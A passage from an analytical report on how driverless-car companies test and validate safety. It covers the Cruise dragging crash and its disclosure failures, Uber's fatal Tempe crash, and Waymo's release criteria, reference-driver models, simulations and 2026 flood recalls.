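Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts, and they did not observe release decisions or inspect test records. The interviews therefore show the range of methods in use, but not how common each one is or how strictly companies apply it. One participant described organizing the evidence into a safety case, but said that its top-level question, what counts as "safe enough", remained hard to resolve.

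## Cruise and Uber: when staged testing failed

Cruise, a driverless taxi company about 79% owned by General Motors, passed every stage of California's permit system. In August 2023 it won approval to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet. In 2018, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Both companies were testing in stages, and in both cases the safeguard meant to limit harm failed.

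### California's permits and Cruise's expansion

In 2023 a driverless taxi company in California needed permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the car could use public roads. It issued separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether the company could carry passengers and charge them. The DMV's rules set no minimum test mileage for any stage.

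California tightened this system in 2026. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice to a company when they see one of its driverless cars break a traffic law. Companies must also direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of an official request. The DMV's new permit rules grew out of an April 2025 draft, which proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles before a passenger car could move to the next stage. The draft also proposed letting the DMV limit a company's fleet, area, hours or speed without suspending its permit.

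Cruise's permissions grew as follows:

| Date | Decision | Area and hours | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | DMV allows driverless testing | Specified streets, day and night | 5 cars |
| September 2021 | DMV allows deployment | Parts of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | – |
| June 2022 | CPUC allows fares | Parts of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 30 cars |
| 10 August 2023 | CPUC allows fares without these limits | Whole city, all hours | No limit |
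| 18 August 2023 | DMV asks Cruise to halve its fleet | Whole city, all hours | 50 cars by day, 150 at night |

Before the August vote, Cruise could already give free driverless rides across the city at any hour. Residents had complained about stranded and erratic cars almost from the start of the service in summer 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive, and critics said the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and the car's passenger was injured, which prompted the DMV's request. Even so, Cruise and the DMV had planned to meet on the morning after the October crash to discuss expanding the fleet again.

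### Seventeen seconds on Fifth Street

In January 2024 Cruise published two investigations it had commissioned (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and criticizes their conclusions.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

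| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
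| 0 | The car's front bumper hits her, but the software records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects that one wheel is turning out of step and begins to stop | – |
| 8.8 | It stops 20 feet further on, with her still underneath | 0 |

The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian for half a minute before the crash. It accelerated while she was in its lane because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crossing. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path,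 so the car did not slow down.

Whether the car could have avoided hitting her depends on when it should have reacted. Exponent calculated that the car had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, which was the moment she landed in its lane. No system can react instantly, so a car that waited until then would have been too late. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, in full view of the car's cameras, and a car that braked for a collision in the next lane would have had those two seconds to react. Exponent is more pessimistic in its summary, where it says the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

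A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which is longer than the 2.9 seconds available. The first impact may therefore not be attributable to the Cruise car if the standard is a careful and competent driver. The dragging clearly is attributable to the car, since Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

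### A hazard that began after the impact

Once the car had stopped, the danger was to the pedestrian underneath it. The software inferred where an impact had occurred from the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. She was lying too low and too close for the laser sensors to detect, except for one raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore mistakenly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

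One side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed. The car caused harm while working as designed, which is the kind of failure that ISO 21448 covers.

The findings of the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent investigations don't show whether Cruise had tested this scenario, in simulation or on a track. Quinn Emanuel left the company's safety processes out of its review, and Exponent did not assess Cruise's overall safety systems. Exponent's published report is also heavily redacted. Cruise employees later described the crash as an "insane hypothetical", but that does not show whether they had tested it. As a condition for restoring the permit, the DMV asked Cruise to show how it had tested and validated its changes.

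Developers can easily miss such a hazard if they test only for collisions. A simulation that ends at first contact can produce a collision rate, but it doesn't show what the car does next. To test the next ten seconds, engineers would need a simulator that models a body under the car, what the sensors could detect of it and how it affects the wheels.

### A fallback manoeuvre that caused more harm

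A driverless car needs a fallback for situations it cannot handle. The industry calls the goal of this fallback a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way of traffic. Koopman objects to the name because the technical definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least dangerous option.

Cruise's software chose its fallback based on where the impact occurred. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place after a frontal collision with a person, but it responded as it would to a side collision, by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so after stopping for about a twentieth of a second, it started moving again to reach a better position.

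Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already begun pulling over without waiting for them. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because the woman's legs had held back a wheel, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. The stop happened to protect her from worse injuries.

Pulling over makes sense after many minor collisions, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another crash. Cruise had been strongly criticized for blocking streets, and Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design. He recommends that a car that has hit something wait briefly for a remote assistant and not move until it knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. Waiting blocks a lane, usually for a short time. Treating a pull-over as safe by default avoids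 that inconvenience at the risk of an unlikely but severe injury.

### What Cruise left out

An engineer reported the dragging on Cruise's internal channel at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met its regulators that day. In a meeting to prepare for briefing NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue". Cruise still decided to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions.

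The plan failed at NHTSA because the presenter had a poor internet connection, paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full video within hours, but Cruise did not report the dragging in writing until its third report to the agency, a month after the crash.

The DMV says the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full version, though connection problems may have hidden the end. The disagreement hardly matters, because Cruise did not tell the DMV in words what had happened, and the DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. Only the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly that day, and they noticed at once that the car had moved with the woman beneath it.

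Cruise gave journalists worse information. Hours after its leaders knew about the dragging, the company was still telling them that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact. Executives were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan.

Quinn Emanuel blamed all this on poor leadership and misjudgement, and found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, and interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. Some of those employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. In November 2024, after the report, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

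The omission directly affected the next stage, because a DMV official told Cruise that the agency wanted to finish dealing with the crash before considering the company's expansion plan. Leaving out the dragging made the crash look like bad luck caused by a reckless human driver, when the DMV also needed to consider that the car could drive off with a person underneath.

### Suspension, recall and closure

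On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge their safety. The company could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension moved it back to the first stage of the permit system.

Cruise paused its driverless service in every city a few days later. In November it recalled the driving software on 950 cars and promised to install an update it had written before any car drove without a supervisor again. With the update, the car would have stayed stationary in the October crash instead of pulling over. Fixing that fault does not show that the software can handle other situations after a crash.

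The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Cruise dismissed nine other executives, laid off 24% of its employees and cancelled its expansion plans, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The company later tested with safety drivers in other states but never reopened its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

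### Uber's safety driver in Tempe

Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed down before the first impact. But the Uber crash shows that a person behind the wheel does not guarantee supervision.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. A modified Volvo running Uber's software approached at about 43 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in less than 3 seconds.

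The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

The software had detected the emergency by 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. The software then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

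These choices left the safety driver as the main protection. She had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her inattention as the probable cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely needs help. In late 2017 Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It recorded video of its drivers but seldom checked it, so managers did not know how well the drivers were working as a safeguard.

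### Injuries to test drivers

Attentive safety drivers can be hurt too. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries to safety drivers testing robotaxis for Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash from sudden braking and swerving. The figures come from federal workplace safety data that the news site TechCrunch obtained.

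One Waymo car braked so hard when it detected children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. In another, the steering wheel spun and injured a driver's hand as the car reversed unexpectedly. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes for objects the software had detected by mistake. One driver said the whole system occasionally shut down, which caused abrupt braking even at high speed.

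Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* relies on the same TechCrunch investigation, so it does not independently confirm these accounts. It adds that the data are incomplete because employers must report only some injuries. Without the number of miles or hours driven, nobody can calculate an injury rate or tell whether either company is improving. Where the cars braked for children, that may have been the right response.

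The injuries do show the risk of braking too readily, the opposite of Uber's decision to delay braking. A car that reacts to every possible hazard will sometimes injure its occupants, though waiting for certainty may kill someone outside. Developers need to measure both kinds of error during supervised testing, because counting only collisions would miss a car that frequently throws its test driver against the seat belt.

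### What makes a stage count as evidence

Testing with a safety driver shows how the car and driver perform together. A company has to test separately whether the driver provides real protection. It could introduce surprise faults on a closed track and measure how quickly drivers take over, then check samples of cabin video for whether they are equally alert on ordinary shifts. It needs to test fallback manoeuvres just as carefully, including in tests that begin after a collision.

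Statistical methods for judging a stage of testing also depend on complete reports. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a company that concealed one death could finish testing about 3.7 billion miles too soon. Cruise did not conceal the collision itself, but a regulator who knew only about the impact would have investigated the wrong fault. Companies therefore have to report what the car did before, during and after an incident, whoever caused it.

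A company also needs to decide in advance which events will make it return to the previous stage. Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record did not justify grounding them, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars drove around San Francisco without supervisors for three more weeks.

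That record covered more than five million miles without a pedestrian injury. By the formula for a clean record, it was consistent with as many as three such injuries in the next five million miles. It also contained almost no evidence about how a Cruise car would behave with an injured person underneath it.

A rule written before the crash could have required Cruise to put safety drivers back in every car after any unexplained movement following a collision, until engineers had found the cause and tested a fix. Executives would not have had to decide, the day after the crash, whether the cars' overall record outweighed a new kind of failure. A step back can also be narrower, such as the 2026 ban that kept Waymo's cars off freeways.

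## Waymo before release: simulated crashes and twelve approval criteria

Waymo, the driverless taxi business of Google's parent company Alphabet, sets its safety targets before it reviews a release, so its executives do not have to choose a standard after seeing the results. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company holds a review before any safety-relevant software update, move into a new area or change to a new type of vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria for these reviews. It describes what Waymo measures, but not the scores a release must reach.

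### Twelve criteria and one board

The criteria fall into four broad groups.

| Group | Criteria | What Waymo assesses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have dealt with hazards and attacks, and shown that the system meets its requirements | Hazard analysis, hardware and software tests |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users | Crashes, unfinished trips, traffic violations and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists | Staged conflicts, simulation, road driving |
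| Severe and unresolved risks | High-severity assessment; conservative severity estimates; risk management | How the car handles situations that could badly injure someone, and which known problems remain | Simulation, investigation of faults |
| Operation | Field safety | New dangers that appear in service | Monitoring of the fleet |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, while others check whether people have finished a piece of work properly. For the conservative severity estimates, engineers take each software fault, assume the worst injury it could plausibly cause, and trace its origin. In risk management, any risk that stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue", with a deadline and a required review. The high-severity assessment also tracks how often testers discover new kinds of dangerous situation, because many more probably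 remain if testers keep finding them.

Waymo predicts collision risk partly from moments when a safety driver took over from the software. Engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise, then check whether its path would have overlapped with anyone else's recorded position. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) used the software version that was in the car at the time, because newer versions already incorporated lessons from those events and could have made the results misleadingly good.

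Three levels of staff take part in each decision. Every method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets in advance and decides on the release. It can refuse approval based on any of the twelve criteria, but missing a target doesn't automatically block a release, and the Board weighs the criteria together without a formula. Favaro and colleagues add that single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past.

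The Board also decides how a release happens. It can rule out driving in dense fog, install the software on a few cars at a time, or cap the fleet's mileage and divide the miles among cities. If the evidence shows that the car injures someone at most once in a million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles limits the expected number of injuries to 0.2. After the launch, the field safety team watches for new dangers, and Waymo can suspend all or part of the service.

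The evidence combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that Waymo considers similar enough. The weight given to the older data depends on how much the software has changed. Setting that weight takes the same kind of judgement as deciding how many miles driven in one city should count towards the next.

### Where the test scenarios come from

The criterion that Waymo has explained most fully is collision avoidance. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe tests in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake hard or swerve. Waymo draws these scenarios from three sources:

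- **Expert design.** Engineers combine types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals, and discard combinations that cannot lead to a conflict. They then add complications such as a low sun, a steep hill or a hidden pedestrian.
- **Human crashes.** National crash databases show whether the list is missing a known type of crash. Because police reports rarely record exactly how people moved beforehand, Waymo also uses video and sensor data from studies of ordinary driving.
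- **Waymo's own driving.** When a test car meets a conflict that is not in the library, engineers add it, along with variations.

For a new city, engineers start with the existing library and add scenarios for whatever is different there.

Most tests begin on a closed track, where drivers act out a conflict at a safe distance and a Waymo car records it with its sensors. Mannequins replace pedestrians when the scene is too dangerous for people. Engineers can then change the recorded positions or speeds to make the conflict more urgent, and test new software on the modified scenario in simulation. If a scenario is too fast for the track, or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram, they create synthetic sensor data. All the scores come from simulation, and engineers use track runs to check that the simulator produces the same outcomes as the real car.

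Waymo wants scenarios that separate good drivers from poor ones. Conflicts that all drivers or no drivers can avoid add little to a comparison. Engineers vary a model driver's reaction time and test statistically whether its failure rate changes. If the rate does not change, they collect more scenarios of that type.

Unlike the Michigan test, this method does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so it cannot estimate a crash rate. It also leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately, and any further collision that follows the car's evasive manoeuvre, such as a lorry hitting the car after it swerves into the next lane.

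### A driver who never looks away

The pass mark comes from NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. No real person drives like this all the time, because everyone occasionally looks away from the road.

In a simulated conflict, the model starts with the same position and speed as the Waymo car. It reacts after a delay of

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

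where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop. Waymo fitted this line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road. After the delay, the model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result.

Waymo makes the test stricter by lowering *a*, and uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. The example of the child behind the parked cars shows the effect, again with invented numbers. A car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared is travelling at 40 km/h when the child appears 18 metres ahead. A model that reacts in 1 second hits the child at about 19 km/h. One that reacts in 0.7 seconds stops 1.4 metres short of the child. A Waymo car that hits the child at 19 km/h would match the slower model and do worse than the faster one.

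Waymo groups scenarios by type of conflict, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. Across each group, its car must have no more collisions and no more "serious injury events" in total than the model, though it does not have to match the model in every scenario. A crash between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of a serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

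Within a group, the car can therefore hit someone the model would have avoided hitting, as long as it prevents another crash that the model would not. Kusano and colleagues defend this by arguing that beating the model every time is not feasible. The model can try every manoeuvre and keep the best one, while a real driver has to choose one without trying them all first.

The model shares the Waymo car's starting point, so if the car approaches a parked lorry too fast, the model also begins too fast, and both may hit a child who steps out. The comparison measures how well the car reacts once a conflict has begun, but not whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

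### Replaying ten years of fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested both abilities in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They collected the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving.

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes in those years, and records were available for 92. The researchers left out crashes on roads that had changed or had speed limits above 45 mph, and did not replace motorcyclists, heavy vehicles or cars towing trailers. That left 72 crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing who had requested the work or why.

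Each crash had an initiator, who made the first unexpected move, and most also had a responder. The researchers replaced one driver at a time, which gave 91 simulations. They started the Waymo car well before the conflict and timed its approach so that it would collide if it did not react to the other vehicle. The other road user never tried to avoid the crash, even if the real one had. They ran every simulation five times and kept the worst result.

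| Waymo's role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes how the Waymo car handled both roles in a crash whose real initiator had sped through a red light. In the initiator's place, the Waymo car kept to the speed limit and stopped at the light. In the responder's place, it had a green light but detected the speeding car, predicted that the other car would not stop, and slowed down to let it pass.

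The three unchanged crashes all involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind. The four less severe ones began when someone turned left across its path. In one of these, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the risk from 48% to 37%. Waymo claims in its summary that the car avoided the vast majority of responder crashes without braking hard or swerving, but the study reports this for 20 of the 32 avoided crashes (62.5%).

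The perfect score for initiators is less impressive because the human initiators had run red lights, failed to give way or drifted out of their lanes, and Waymo designs its car not to do these things. Crashes caused by people contain few of the mistakes that only a computer would make, such as Uber's software discarding a pedestrian's earlier path each time it reclassified her. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not cover new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

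The responder results are more informative, but the comparison favors any replacement driver because every human in the sample had crashed. A replacement could do worse only by making the crash more severe, and a second ordinary driver would also have avoided some of these crashes. NIEON is a harder standard, since Kusano and colleagues report that it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the responder in reconstructed fatal crashes.

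The reconstructions also relied mainly on police records, which seldom mention other traffic. A van that hid the other car from view in the real crash would probably be missing from the simulation. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, so five nearly identical runs do not show how the car would cope when its sensors did worse. Some of the intersection crashes were close enough for a small difference to change the result. The samples are also small. As responder, the Waymo car avoided all ten pedestrians who crossed its path or were already in it, but even in a random sample of such crashes, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

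Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) linked the research to companies' efforts to persuade the public and regulators that their cars are safer. Claims Journal's *Alphabet's Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) noted that the research was not an independent assessment. Waymo never presented the study as sufficient on its own. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already rejected judging readiness from simulation alone or driving alone.

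### A model driver that can be surprised

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("reference driver"), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. ReD also predicts what the person would do, and can slow down before a conflict starts. It runs without human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published the research behind it in *Nature Communications*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, a likely collision is a very unwelcome surprise. The model repeats four steps:

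1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size changes. If the change is too small, the model does not detect it.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that follow the rules of the road, but it relaxes this assumption if the vehicle breaks them.
3. It checks its current plan against these paths. The worse the plan looks, the faster "surprise" builds up.
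4. When surprise reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one that best balances avoiding a crash against keeping its speed, staying in lane and driving smoothly.

In one simulation, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The modeled driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, and surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to build up. Moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, so the driver begins to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

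The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third, in which a car turns right at a red light without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a Canadian driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model applies beyond the cases it was fitted to, though each conflict involved only one other vehicle.

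### One oncoming car, three verdicts

Another conflict shows how much the pass mark depends on the model. An oncoming car leaves its lane at a shallow angle and heads straight for the driver. It might continue across the road or return to its lane, so neither side is clearly safe. Most of the 21 or 22 people who faced this situation in a British driving simulator crashed.

The full model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. Schumann and colleagues also tested a version that considered ten times as many plans, and one that made a single, exact prediction of the other car's path. Suppose a driverless car crashes in 60% of runs, and passes if it does no worse than the model:

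| Model driver | Crashes | Verdict on a car that crashes in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.3% | Pass |
| Ten times as many plans | 51.6% | Fail |
| No uncertainty about the other car | 0% | Fail |

The driverless car behaves identically in all three rows. The full model is the fairest description of attentive people, who do crash in this situation. The version without uncertainty avoided every crash by steering towards the opposite lane, but this worked because the other car kept coming across. If the other car had turned back early, the same swerve could have caused a collision. Judging the driverless car against that version would mean blaming it for not knowing in advance what the other car would do.

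The middle row is harder to dismiss. People consider few plans in a second or two because their brains are limited, but a computer has no reason to share that limit and doesn't have to move a foot between pedals. A regulator would choose the full model if driverless cars only had to be no worse than attentive humans, but would ask for something stricter if they had to avoid every crash that a machine reasonably could. Xiao and colleagues met the same problem when they got different shares of blame for the same crashes from different models of a competent driver.

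Replacing NIEON with ReD could therefore raise or lower the pass mark. NIEON gets the best result of three manoeuvres without having to choose between them, so it may avoid a crash in an ambiguous conflict where ReD would not. ReD can be the stricter standard where a careful driver would have slowed down in advance. Waymo's announcement does not compare its car's scores against the two models.

### Elephants, tornadoes and missing measurements

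Both models can evaluate only the scenarios that Waymo gives them. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which can create scenarios that its cars have never encountered. It generates what the car's cameras and lidar (laser scanners) would detect, and responds as the simulated car moves. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind world model trained on a large, varied collection of videos. Further training enabled it to produce lidar data that match Waymo's own sensors.

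Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's route, by rearranging the road, signals and other traffic, or by describing what they want in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a lorry facing the wrong way and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Waymo says this gives the most realistic results because it begins with real footage. But a dashcam does not measure distance, so the model still has to infer the lidar data.

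The announcement supports its claims of realism with example videos and interactive scenes but gives no measurements of accuracy. It does not report how closely generated lidar matches real lidar, whether the software detects a generated pedestrian at the same distance as a real one, or how often crashes on the track also occur in the model. Waymo already compared its older simulator with track tests, and it could check the new model in a similar way by withholding some recorded events from training, recreating them, and seeing whether the software brakes at the same moment.

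Waymo's fleet has no recording of an elephant to compare with a generated one. Engineers could still test how well the model generates large animals that are missing from the training that adapts it to Waymo's sensors. They would leave horses out of that training, then compare generated horses with recorded ones.

Better-looking simulations can make errors harder to notice. Waymo explains that older methods, which rebuild a scene from recordings, produce visibly broken images when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The World Model still produces convincing images, so an engineer gets no visual warning to ignore the result when the simulated event is wrong. Learned simulators for robot arms have shown grasps succeeding that should have failed, and the announcement does not rule out a similar bias on the road, with near misses shown where there should have been crashes.

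A failure in a World Model simulation still gives engineers something to investigate, but a pass is much less useful until Waymo measures how often the model is wrong. One published scene shows furniture floating in a flooded cul-de-sac, yet Waymo's cars failed in real floods that year, as the next section describes. Favaro and colleagues write that new methods often start as background information for the Board and become formal criteria only after an internal trial, which is a sensible way to treat the World Model.

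### What an outsider can check

Waymo says it published its criteria because the industry has not agreed on how to show that a driverless car is ready. The company hopes to influence other developers and future regulation, and to help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" means. Favaro and colleagues warn other companies that copying the twelve criteria would not be enough without the engineering and management behind them.

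Waymo's publications give outsiders enough detail to criticise its tests usefully. They can see, for example, that the collision tests leave out follow-on crashes, or that NIEON is given the Waymo car's speed. With Cruise, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested what its car would do after hitting someone. Waymo has also released research code for its active inference model under a licence that allows non-commercial benchmarking, so other researchers can test it themselves.

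They cannot use it to check an approval, because that also requires the scenarios, the model's settings and the Waymo car's results. Waymo chooses the scenarios, sets the model's reaction time, runs the simulator and decides whether the score is good enough. The specialists who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, which should help them notice weak arguments, but both groups work inside Waymo.

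Regulation does not fully close this gap. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examined United Nations and European Union rules and found that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. It identified the criteria for acceptable risk as a weakness. For example, the UN rule does not tie the human baseline to the car's operating conditions.

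Waymo tightens its targets as the service grows, so it could reasonably object that a public threshold would soon be out of date. Publishing the targets for each release afterwards would avoid that problem. A short table could give the number of scenarios, the model driver's crashes and the Waymo car's crashes for each group of conflicts. Waymo has disclosed this kind of evidence before, when Kusano and colleagues presented test results for San Francisco and Phoenix in 2022.

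Waymo would reveal the most by publishing the collision rate it predicted for each city before opening there, alongside the actual rate. Outsiders could then judge how far to trust its simulations for the next city. The company already checks internally whether its cars perform as predicted.

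## Waymo in 2026: floods, freeways and a stage reversed

Waymo reviews every safety-relevant release against its twelve criteria, but some faults appeared only in public service. In 2026 its driverless taxis drove into floodwater in Texas and Georgia, and into closed freeway lanes in Arizona and California. The company issued a series of recalls, and in November California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo's cars still crash far less often than human drivers do, which is consistent with these failures because most of them caused no crash.

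### A car that slowed but did not stop

On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek. Earlier that month another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the same city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt in either case.

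The same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and kept the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, covers 3,791 vehicles, estimates that all of them had the defect, and leaves the space for the cause blank.

The new limits shrank the operational design domain but did not change what a car would do if it met deep water anyway. They also relied on Waymo knowing in advance where floods were likely. On 20 May an empty car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert. If Waymo's limits depended on such alerts, the limits would have taken effect too late.

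Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It had carried no passengers in San Antonio since late April, although it had already resumed driving empty cars there. About a week after the Atlanta incident, Waymo said it was carrying passengers again in all the cities where it had paused (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026)).

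The recall documents from May contain only the interim limits. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, required the company to describe it in an amended report.

### One flooded street and a hundred tests

The San Antonio car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. The Next Web attributes this to the software having no rule that would have forced a stop. Waymo's recall report does not confirm that explanation.

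Two months earlier, Waymo had published a scene of a flooded cul-de-sac generated by its World Model, but that doesn't show whether the company had simulated the case that failed, which involved a faster road. Besides a simulator that can produce realistic images of water, testing the car's response requires many simulated floods and a decision about what the car should do in each.

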